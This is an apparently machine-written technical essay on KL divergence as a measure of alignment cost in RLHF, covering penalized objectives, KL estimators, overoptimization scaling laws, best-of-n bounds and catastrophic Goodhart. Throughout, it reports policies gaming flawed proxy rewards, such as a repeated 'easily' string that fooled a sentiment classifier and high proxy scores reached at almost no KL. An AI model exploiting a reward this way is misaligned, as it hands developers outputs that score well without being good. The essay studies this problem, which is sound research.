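# KL divergence from the reference policy as a measure of alignment cost

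## What KL divergence measures and why post-training uses it

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Kullback and Leibler introduced it in 1951. Developers of language models now use it to track how much a model changes in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions or solves problems. They subtract a multiple of the divergence from the score that training maximizes, and they plot the score against it. They also often treat it as a measure of what the model lost in exchange for whatever the training achieved.

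A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers call the model a policy, π, and write π(y|x) for the probability it assigns to response y given prompt x. They measure drift from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually a frozen copy of the model that training started from.

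The score often comes from a reward model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a passage. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to score continuations so that the one a person had picked tended to score highest. Finally, they used reinforcement learning (RL), which samples responses from the policy and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model's score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, which is what the designers actually want. In mathematics and code, a program can check the answer instead, which is called RL with verifiable rewards.

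Alignment cost is anything valuable that a model loses, or risks losing, as training pushes it towards a reward. The model can lose knowledge, variety in its outputs, or the habit of refusing dangerous requests. KL divergence is a candidate measure of that cost.

### The definition, and why direction matters

For a single prompt the definition is

D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

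To compute the KL divergence from the reference policy, we take the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made each response, then average over the responses that the trained policy gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, one blunt and one polite. The reference policy gives the blunt one 90% of the time and the polite one 10%. After training, the split is even. The polite response is now 5 times as likely as before (logarithm 1.61), and the blunt one is five ninths as likely (logarithm −0.59). The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted equally because the trained policy gives each response half the time, which comes to 0.51 nats. A policy that always gave the polite response would have a KL of log 10, or 2.3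 nats. More generally, a policy that keeps only the responses in some group, in their old proportions, has a KL of log(1/p), where p is the group's total probability under the reference. A KL of 6.9 nats is therefore enough for a policy to always produce a kind of response that the reference produced once in a thousand tries.

Swapping the roles gives the forward KL, D(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference policy's responses. In the example it is 0.37 nats instead of 0.51. If training removes the polite response altogether, the KL is only 0.105 nats, while the forward KL is infinite. The version used in post-training heavily penalizes responses that the reference policy would hardly ever give, but barely penalizes the loss of old responses. Practitioners still call it a "KL distance", although it lacks the formal properties of a distance, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning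 from Human Feedback*. Post-training uses this direction largely for convenience, because training already samples from the policy, whereas the forward KL needs samples from the reference. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, give this as the reason RL from human feedback rarely uses the forward KL.

Because a response's probability is a product over tokens, its log ratio is a sum over tokens, and the KL of whole responses breaks up in the same way:

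D(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π Σ_t D( π(·|h_t) ‖ π_ref(·|h_t) ).

Here h_t is the prompt plus everything written before token t, and E_π is the average over the trained policy's responses. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) states this chain rule exactly for strings of any length. A drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 0.24 nats over a 24-token continuation and 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer, so a figure in nats means little without the response length and whether it is a total or a per-token average. The figure also covers only the prompts used to measure it and the text that the trained policy now writes.

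### The penalized objective and its optimum

With a KL penalty, training maximizes

J(π) = E_π(r) − β · D(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward and β the charge per nat. The best possible policy has an exact formula, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Since r equals β · log exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · E_π log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β)) ).

The bottom of that fraction looks like a policy, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum over all responses Z, and divide by it:

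π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β) / Z.

Substituting π_opt back in gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · D(π ‖ π_opt).

Z does not depend on π, and the last KL term is zero only when π equals π_opt, so the maximum is at π_opt. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory.

Suppose the polite response in the earlier example has a reward of 1 and the blunt one has a reward of 0. At β = 0.455, the factor exp(r/β) is 9 for the polite response, which raises its weight from 0.1 to 0.9. This matches the blunt response's weight, so the optimum is the same even split as before. Average reward rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and subtracting the penalty of 0.23 leaves a net gain of 0.17. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the polite response gets over 99.9% of the probability. A response that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward.

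In practice, training only approaches this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum for one task, and found that their policies were well short of it after two million sampled continuations. Longer training closed most of the gap.

KL is a penalty in this objective because a developer put it there and chose its weight, β. The formula doesn't show whether the model lost anything of value during training.

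### Why developers added the penalty

Researchers used the KL penalty before applying it to language models trained with human feedback. In 2017, Jaques and colleagues used KL control to tune a sequence model on rewards from music theory. PPO was for years the standard RL algorithm for language models. Its original paper included a variant that doubled or halved β to keep KL near a target, as Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10*.

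Ziegler and colleagues had a practical reason to do something similar. Runs with the same β and different random seeds ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. So in some experiments they fixed a target KL and let β chase it:

e_t = clip( (KL_t − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_(t+1) = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t)

β grows when KL is above the target, which strengthens the penalty and pulls the policy back toward the reference, and shrinks when KL is below it. Clipping limits each change in β to 2%. The target was 6 nats for vividly descriptive continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones. Since the continuations were 24 tokens long, 10 nats is about 0.4 nats per token. That is enough for the policy to always write the sort of text that the reference policy would produce once in about 22,000 tries.

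"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives three reasons for the KL penalty. First, the reward model was trained on samples from the reference policy and could not be trusted on text very different from them. Second, the penalty rewards the policy for keeping some variety in its responses. Third, in the paper's style tasks, people judged only style, so the penalty was needed to keep responses coherent and on topic.

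Without a KL penalty, a policy trained against an automatic sentiment classifier answered unrelated passages with the same string, ending "easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with a plain bonus for randomness also produced gibberish, so randomness alone was not what kept the language intact. The pull towards the reference kept text readable but did not make it what people wanted, as a coding error showed. The error flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty. People had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, though still in natural language.

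Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, gave a reason to use the penalty even when the reward is flawless. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, so a model trained on a perfect reward for stories would tell only one story. With the penalty, the optimal policy follows Bayes' rule, where the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π_opt is the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes the reward as a log likelihood, with a stronger penalty producing a smaller update.

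This reading is hard to reconcile with the idea of KL as a cost, because if training is an update on evidence, a large KL may just mean that the evidence was strong. But the reward counts as evidence only by definition. Korbak and colleagues assume rewards that are never positive and define exp(r) as the probability that a response counts as optimal, and nothing guarantees that a real reward model's scores behave like that. They also concede that the view gives little guidance on settings such as β. It explains the form of the penalty well but doesn't establish how large a KL is too large.

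Lambert describes current practice as a small fixed β or, in many recipes with verifiable rewards, no penalty at all.

### What a KL value guarantees

Two theorems from information theory do give KL some force. Take any event A, such as "the response contains a false date". By Pinsker's inequality,

|π(A) − π_ref(A)| ≤ √(D(π ‖ π_ref) / 2).

At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, no event's probability can have moved by more than about 0.07, and neither can the average of any loss scored between 0 and 1. At 0.51 nats, the figure in the two-response example, the bound is 0.505, and the true shift was 0.4. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out. The targets of 6 and 10 nats are far above that. The bound depends on the total divergence for the response, so it is also uninformative for a long answer that drifts by 0.01 nats per token.

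By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between two policies cannot increase when each response is replaced by a summary computed from it, such as its length, a sentiment score, or a judge's verdict of safe or unsafe. This follows from the chain rule. The KL between the response distributions equals the KL between the summary distributions plus the average KL that remains among responses with the same summary, and neither part can be negative.

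For rare events, this gives a tighter limit than Pinsker's inequality. If the summary is whether the event happened, and the event has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, a KL of 0.01 nats allows that probability to rise to about one in 640. This is well within the 0.07 increase that Pinsker's inequality allows, but it is still about 1,500 times the original probability.

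A large KL divergence from the reference policy can occur without any change in the quality of a model's answers. For example, if a model used to open with any of a thousand greetings, equally often, and now always uses the same one, its KL divergence from the reference is 6.9 nats, but its answers may be exactly as good as before.

### How estimates of KL come to differ

Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so training code estimates KL from samples. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three estimators. The first, k1, is the log ratio log(π/π_ref) of a sampled response, which is right on average but noisy and often negative. The second, k2, is half the square of k1, which is less noisy but biased. The third, k3, adds π_ref/π − 1 to k1. The added term averages to zero, so k3 is also right on average, and k3 is never negative. For two normal distributions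 0.005 nats apart, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true KL, while that of k3 was 1.4 times. At 0.5 nats, k2 was 25% too high on average, and Schulman judged k3 to be strictly better.

Schulman's k3 estimator of KL can be much noisier than k1 for language models. Amini and colleagues took a GPT-2 model tuned towards positive film reviews and estimated its KL over whole responses. Most estimators gave 6.76 nats, but k3 gave 6.28, with a single-sample standard deviation of 2.54, against 0.16 for k1. This happened because the reference policy gave occasional negative reviews a far higher probability than the tuned model did, which makes the ratio in k3 very large. Their own estimator computes the next-token KL exactly at each step of a sampled response, and reduced the standard deviation to 0.11.

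Codebases use different KL estimators. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists k1 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, and k3 for DeepSeekMath. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 estimates neither direction of KL when the tokens come from any source other than the policy being scored.

The larger differences arise when the estimate is used in training. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate through it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) showed that these are far from equivalent. Subtracting k1 from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Adding k1 to the loss gives an average gradient of zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely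 at every β tested.

The popular algorithm GRPO puts k3 in the loss, which was stable but amounts to penalizing a forward KL at each token. Its pull toward the reference policy also levels off as a response becomes more likely. By Liu and colleagues' formulas, when a response has become a thousand times more likely, the pull is 6.9 under the correct gradient and about 1 under GRPO's. When Shah and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward outperformed k3 in the loss by a relative margin of about 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training task. The same reported β may therefore correspond to quite different levels of restraint in two papers.

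### Three tests of a cost measure

A measure of alignment cost would have to meet three conditions. First, it should rise with the loss, so that among otherwise similar runs, those that drift further lose more. Second, it should be comparable across training methods, so that 10 nats of drift from RL does as much harm as 10 nats from best-of-n, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Third, a small value should guarantee a small loss, even for harms that nobody thought to measure. Pinsker's inequality gives this guarantee only when the loss is bounded and the divergence is a small fraction of a nat, far below the 6 to 10 nats at which Ziegler and colleagues trained.

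## Reward model overoptimization and the amount of KL spent

Overoptimization is the best-documented harm that grows with KL. As a policy trains against a proxy reward, its true reward usually rises at first and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) fitted equations to this pattern as a function of KL. Researchers now routinely plot results against KL to compare alignment methods.

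### The gold reward experiment

Measuring true reward with people is expensive, because every stage of training needs fresh human judgements. Gao and colleagues instead treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, and called it the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels.

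They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or the RL algorithm PPO, and tracked the gold score. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment that tested its effect. They scaled the gold score so that the reference policy averaged 0 and the variance was 1.

With d standing for the square root of KL, two equations fitted the gold score R:

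best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

RL: R = d · (a − b · log d)

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants a and b (α and β in their paper) separately for each method and proxy. For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score is a − 2bd, so the score peaks at d = a/(2b), where the KL is a²/(4b²) and the score is a²/(4b). The score returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. Beyond that point, the optimized policy is worse than the reference.

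For RL, the slope is a − b − b · log d. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b · d. It returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The slope is infinite at d = 0, so the equation can't be right for very small KLs.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n equation after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the gold score peaked at a larger KL and reached a higher value. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

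For a fixed method and a fixed reward model, KL predicts when the harm begins. Runs that drift further from the reference policy are better until the peak, so KL measures alignment cost only after that point. The position of the peak depends on the quality of the reward model.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses according to a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado. The proxy rated it much higher than the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model is itself only a stand-in for human judgement.

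### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, this much true reward:

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of true reward, so further optimization is never harmful. Since the gold score did fall, the proxies must have had errors of another kind. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Heavy-tailed errors, where extreme overestimates are too common, are another possible cause.

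### How much KL best-of-n uses

Best-of-n involves no training, so it produces no new model weights from which to compute probabilities. Researchers usually calculate its KL with the formula log n − (n−1)/n.

To derive it, rank all the reference policy's responses by proxy reward, and let u be the fraction that score no higher than a given response. For one random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, the density of u is n · u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 responses must all fall below it. The KL is the average log ratio of these densities:

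∫ n · u^(n−1) · log( n · u^(n−1) ) du = log n − (n−1)/n,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. For n = 1,000 this gives 5.9 nats, and for n = 60,000 it gives 10.0 nats. Multiplying the number of samples by 60 therefore adds only about 4 nats.

The calculation treats u as continuous, which is accurate only if each response has negligible probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the KL. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n approaches a policy that always gives the better response, which has a KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and grows without bound as n increases.

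Beirami and colleagues also showed that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is 0.02 nats for n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁸. The formula is nearly exact for long free-form responses and moderate n, but can be badly wrong for short answers. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the same bound under weaker assumptions and found that equality holds when rewards are continuous and no two responses share a reward.

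Best-of-n sampling can change behaviour a great deal with very little KL divergence from the reference policy. The best of 10 responses scores higher than a fresh response from the reference policy up to 91% of the time (10/11), measured by the same reward used to select it. The KL divergence of best-of-10 sampling is at most 1.4 nats.

### RL uses more KL for the same gain

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, RL used far more KL than best-of-n, both before the gold score improved and before it declined. Since the formula can only overstate the KL of best-of-n, the true difference is at least as large as the reported one.

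Their explanation is that best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. RL changes the policy again at every step, and without a penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of those changes may be unrelated to the reward, and these add to KL without changing either score, as in the earlier greetings example.

The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead. RL started with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n. Treating KL as the cost would have made RL look like the more damaging method. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods, and add that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with little KL. KL therefore fails the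 second test of a cost measure, that equal amounts should mean equal harm regardless of method.

Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy reached at a given KL but did not change its gold score at that KL. The penalty made training settle at a lower KL, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, which slows drift even without an explicit penalty.

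Their RL equation has a further implication. Suppose developers collect new labels and retrain the reward model k times during training, and each round covers a distance of d/k. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)) = d · (a − b · log d) + b · d · log k.

The final policy is as far from the reference, but its gold score is higher by b · d · log k. Gao and colleagues didn't run this experiment, and the formula must fail once the rounds become very short. Still, it suggests that overoptimization depends on how far the policy has moved since the reward model was last trained on its output.

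### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on pairs of responses that people have compared. It turns round the formula for the optimal policy, π_opt, to get

r = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z.

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the comparison. Training then raises the log ratio of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one.

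Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human ones. For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. The runs with the loosest KL constraints did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data, then got worse as their KL kept growing.

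The RL equation of Gao and colleagues fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n equation, fit about equally well. The data are solid evidence for the hump, but they aren't enough to distinguish between these two curves.

How far KL could rise before overoptimization set in also varied between models. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the larger ones and began to decline almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. A KL that is safe for one model and method therefore may not be safe for another.

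### The square-root limit on reward

Gao and colleagues used the square root of KL partly because proxy scores appeared to grow roughly linearly with it at high KL. A mathematical argument explains this growth with only one assumption about the reward.

The identity J(π) = β · log Z − β · D(π ‖ π_opt) implies that no policy can score above β · log Z on the penalized objective. Write K for D(π ‖ π_ref) and μ for the average reward under the reference policy. Then for every policy and every positive β,

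E_π(r) − μ ≤ β · K + β · log E_ref exp((r − μ)/β).

Now assume that the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, meaning roughly that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, E_ref exp(t(r − μ)) ≤ exp(t²σ²/2) for every t. Setting t = 1/β gives

E_π(r) − μ ≤ β · K + σ²/(2β).

This holds for any β, so we can choose the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, β = σ/√(2K). The two terms are then equal, and their sum is the limit:

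E_π(r) − μ ≤ σ · √(2K).

Mroueh stresses that no algorithm can exceed this limit, because the limit depends only on the rewards of the reference policy's responses. If high rewards are more common than the assumption allows, the limit is looser. For one such class of rewards, it gains a term proportional to K itself.

The same argument applied to −r limits how far a reward can fall. This bound holds for any sub-Gaussian quantity, including the true reward and qualities nobody measured, so limiting KL provides some guarantee of safety. But the guarantee is weak at the KLs used in practice. At 10 nats, the average can fall by up to 4.5σ. For a normally distributed quality, a drop that large would make the average response as bad as the worst of about 250,000 responses from the reference policy.

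Mroueh also offers an explanation for why true reward rises and then falls. If the proxy overestimates the true reward by more as the policy moves away from the reference, the upper bound on true reward becomes a square-root term minus a term linear in KL. This resembles the best-of-n equation, a√K − bK. However, the subtracted term uses the KL of the policy that is optimal for the true reward, which nobody has. The theorem also assumes the growing overestimate, so it doesn't explain its cause.

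### An exact formula for the gain

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replaced the upper limit with an exact value. For the optimal policy, log(π_opt/π_ref) = r/β − log Z. Averaging both sides over the optimal policy's responses gives its KL, and averaging over the reference policy's responses gives minus its forward KL. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes log Z and leaves

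E_opt(r) − E_ref(r) = β · ( D(π_opt ‖ π_ref) + D(π_ref ‖ π_opt) ).

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. In the earlier example of a blunt and a polite response, the KL was 0.51 nats, the forward KL was 0.37 and β was 0.455. The formula gives 0.455 × (0.51 + 0.37) = 0.4, which equals the rise in average reward. For a reward between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2, so the square-root limit is 0.505.

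When the reward is normally distributed, the square-root law and the Jeffreys formula give the same gain at every β, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues go too far in stating that this result disproves the law. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(r/β) and rescaling it raises its mean by σ²/β and leaves its standard deviation unchanged. The KL is then σ²/(2β²) in both directions, so the Jeffreys formula gives a gain of β · σ²/β² = σ²/β. The square-root formula gives σ · √(σ²/β²) = σ²/β.

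The square-root expression is still a valid upper bound for sub-Gaussian rewards, and it is exact for normally distributed ones. The new formula, which needs no assumption about the tails of the reward distribution, shows that the square root isn't a universal law, since other reward distributions give other curves.

The exact formula gives the gain as the covariance, under the reference policy, between the reward and exp(r/β)/Z. Developers can therefore estimate the best possible trade-off between reward and KL before training by sampling responses from the reference policy and scoring them. About 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, though small values of β need more.

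Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared this best possible curve with real methods on two tasks, summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model and safety with a 7-billion-parameter one. Best-of-n was on or near the curve throughout. PPO and GRPO were well below it at every KL tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. This supports the earlier finding that much of the KL from RL comes from changes that don't raise the reward. But the estimate of the curve reweights 10,000 samples per prompt, so it can't extend beyond a KL of log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, and unpenalized RL can go much further.

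A good trade-off between proxy reward and KL isn't necessarily good for the true reward. If the proxy overrates a response by one point, the optimal policy multiplies that response's weight by an extra factor of exp(1/β). This factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so a weaker penalty magnifies errors more. Averaging several reward models helps if their errors cancel, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove, but not if the models share a fault. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that a softer version of best-of-n, which samples from the n responses with higher-scoring ones more likely, reduces overoptimization when the proxy is poor.

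### How much KL the preference data can justify

The square-root limit holds however well developers know the true reward. With few human comparisons, lack of information about that reward may limit a policy's improvement long before the KL budget does. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) combines both limits in one formula.

In their model, each possible response has a normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and any given response suits a particular prompt with probability p. The developers have M comparisons between pairs of responses. Then no policy with a KL of at most K can gain more than

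σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The first limit, K, comes from the argument above. The second comes from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can expect only an average reward from the rest. It can do no better than choose the best of the 2pM, and the highest of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

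The useful KL budget is therefore about log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. If p is 1% and M is 300,000, the second limit is 8.7 nats. Doubling M adds only 0.69 nats to the budget and raises the maximum gain by about 4%.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) fit clearly better.

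These results establish that the returns to more comparisons diminish very quickly, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula. The researchers used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates the optimal RL policy, and did not train any policies.

The theorem also predicts that the true reward will plateau, whereas Gao and colleagues saw it fall. In the model's best case, the proxy score is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so raising the average proxy score raises the average true reward equally. Extra KL then brings no benefit but does no harm. For the true reward to fall, the proxy must be wrong in a way that its training data don't reveal.

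### High KL without a fall in quality

If the harm comes from errors in the reward, a better reward model should let a policy drift far from the reference policy safely. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried to build such a model in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They started with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly used it to pick the best of 64 responses. Each time, they adjusted the model to lower the winners' scores relative to those of the reference policy's responses, while still requiring it to predict the human preferences in the data. The resulting pessimistic reward model gives high scores only where the data support them.

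They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO with each reward model, with and without a KL penalty. Another language model judged the summaries against human-written ones. The reference policy's summaries won 25.6% of these comparisons.

| Reward model | KL penalty | KL from reference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 9.2 | 40.2% |
| Ordinary | No | 192.6 | 7.2% |
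| Pessimistic | Yes | 11.6 | 36.0% |
| Pessimistic | No | 114.0 | 40.8% |

Removing the KL penalty ruined the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, as the usual interpretation of KL would predict. But it improved the policy trained with the pessimistic reward model, even though that policy's KL rose about tenfold, to 114. The theorems above stop guaranteeing anything far below that value, yet the policy's summaries were as good as those of the best penalized policy.

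However, the unpenalized pessimistic policy, with its higher KL, beat the penalized ordinary one by only 0.6 percentage points. The judge also evaluated only summaries, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model had lost other abilities. For one small model on one dataset, it shows that high KL need not hurt performance on the task being trained.

Developers of large models have since tested a similar idea at much greater scale by dropping the KL penalty in RL with verifiable rewards, which Lambert notes are far less open to overoptimization than a learned reward model. Lambert's example is a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained with β = 0 for about a million episodes. Its reward climbed steadily, while its KL rose and then fluctuated without any sign of trouble.

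Several agent models from 2026 were also trained without a KL penalty. The developers of GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, removed the penalty to speed up improvement. Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

In TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe. It also lowered the reward, so they chose β = 0.

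Training on long agent tasks can become unstable when the policy being trained differs from the copy that wrote the responses. The policy may have changed by the time it learns from a response, and the software that generates text may compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In TMax, this instability grew in tasks with more than 10 turns and was absent in those with fewer than 5. Newer methods therefore ignore tokens on which the two copies disagree too much. This limits how far the policy can move from its recent versions, but not how far the reward can move it from the original model.

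## Heavy-tailed reward error and high reward at almost no KL

Those unpenalized runs drifted far from the reference policy with no sign of trouble, but a policy can also exploit a flawed reward without limit while its KL from the reference stays almost at zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that such policies exist whenever the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that the probability of very high scores falls more slowly than exponentially.

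They write the proxy reward U of a response as its true reward V plus an error X:

U = V + X.

U, V and X each have a probability distribution over the reference policy's responses. Training on U raises some mixture of V and X. According to Kwa and colleagues, if X varies too much, training raises X instead of V.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where the proxy reward grows without limit while the true reward ends up no better than the reference policy's. In the discussion of an earlier post, *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic*, one of its authors explains that "catastrophic" echoes "catastrophic forgetting", where a network loses a skill completely, so the word doesn't refer to a global catastrophe.

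### Light and heavy tails

A reward has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, for every a > 0,

e^(at) · Pr(U > t) → ∞ as t grows.

Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while a reward that exceeds t with probability t^−3 is heavy-tailed. It exceeds 10 once in a thousand responses, while a normally distributed reward exceeds its mean by 10 standard deviations about once in 10²³ responses.

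Suppose a policy gives probability p to responses that score about t, which the reference policy gives with a tiny probability q. Average reward rises by about p · t, and the KL is at most about p · log(1/q), so the KL per point of reward is at most about log(1/q)/t. If reward under the reference policy is normally distributed, this ratio rises with t, and if it is exponentially distributed, the ratio levels off. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, the ratio falls towards zero, so favouring the most extreme responses raises the average with the least KL.

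### The proof

Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if Q is a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some distribution P has a mean above M and D(P ‖ Q) < ε.

To prove it, we shift the rewards so that Q has mean zero and choose c larger than M. For a threshold t above c, let q be the probability that Q assigns to rewards above t. We then build P from Q by multiplying the probability above t by a single factor so that it totals c/t, and scaling the rest down to total 1 − c/t.

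Let A be Q's average reward above t and B its average at or below t. A is greater than t, and B can't be positive because the overall mean is zero. Once t is large, c/t is greater than q, so the construction moves probability upwards and raises the mean by

(c/t − q) · (A − B) > (c/t − q) · t = c − t·q.

Because Q has a finite mean, t·q goes to zero. For a large enough t, the mean of P is therefore above M.

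The KL is easy to write down, because the ratio between P and Q takes only two values:

D(P ‖ Q) = (c/t) · log( (c/t)/q ) + (1 − c/t) · log( (1 − c/t)/(1 − q) ).

The second term is negative when c/t is greater than q. The first is less than (c/t) · log(1/q), because c/t is below 1. Since Q is heavy-tailed, log(1/q) is eventually less than a·t for any positive a we like, and so

D(P ‖ Q) < (c/t) · a·t = a·c.

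We can make a as small as we like, so the KL goes to zero while the mean stays above M.

### A worked example

Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability t^−3 for every t above 1. Its average is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87. Responses whose reward exceeds a high threshold t score 1.5t on average. The table shows two ways of making such responses more likely.

| Threshold t | Probability above t, reference | Probability above t, new policy | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) |
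|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^−12 | 0.001 | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 |

In the first row, the new policy gives a response worth about 15,000 once in a thousand times, which adds 15 to the average reward. These responses are a billion times more likely than under the reference policy, but they add only about 0.02 to the KL, because the logarithm of a billion is 20.7 and it is multiplied by their probability of 0.001. In the second row, the threshold is 100 times higher and the policy's responses exceed it 100 times less often, so the gain is the same and the KL is about 70 times smaller.

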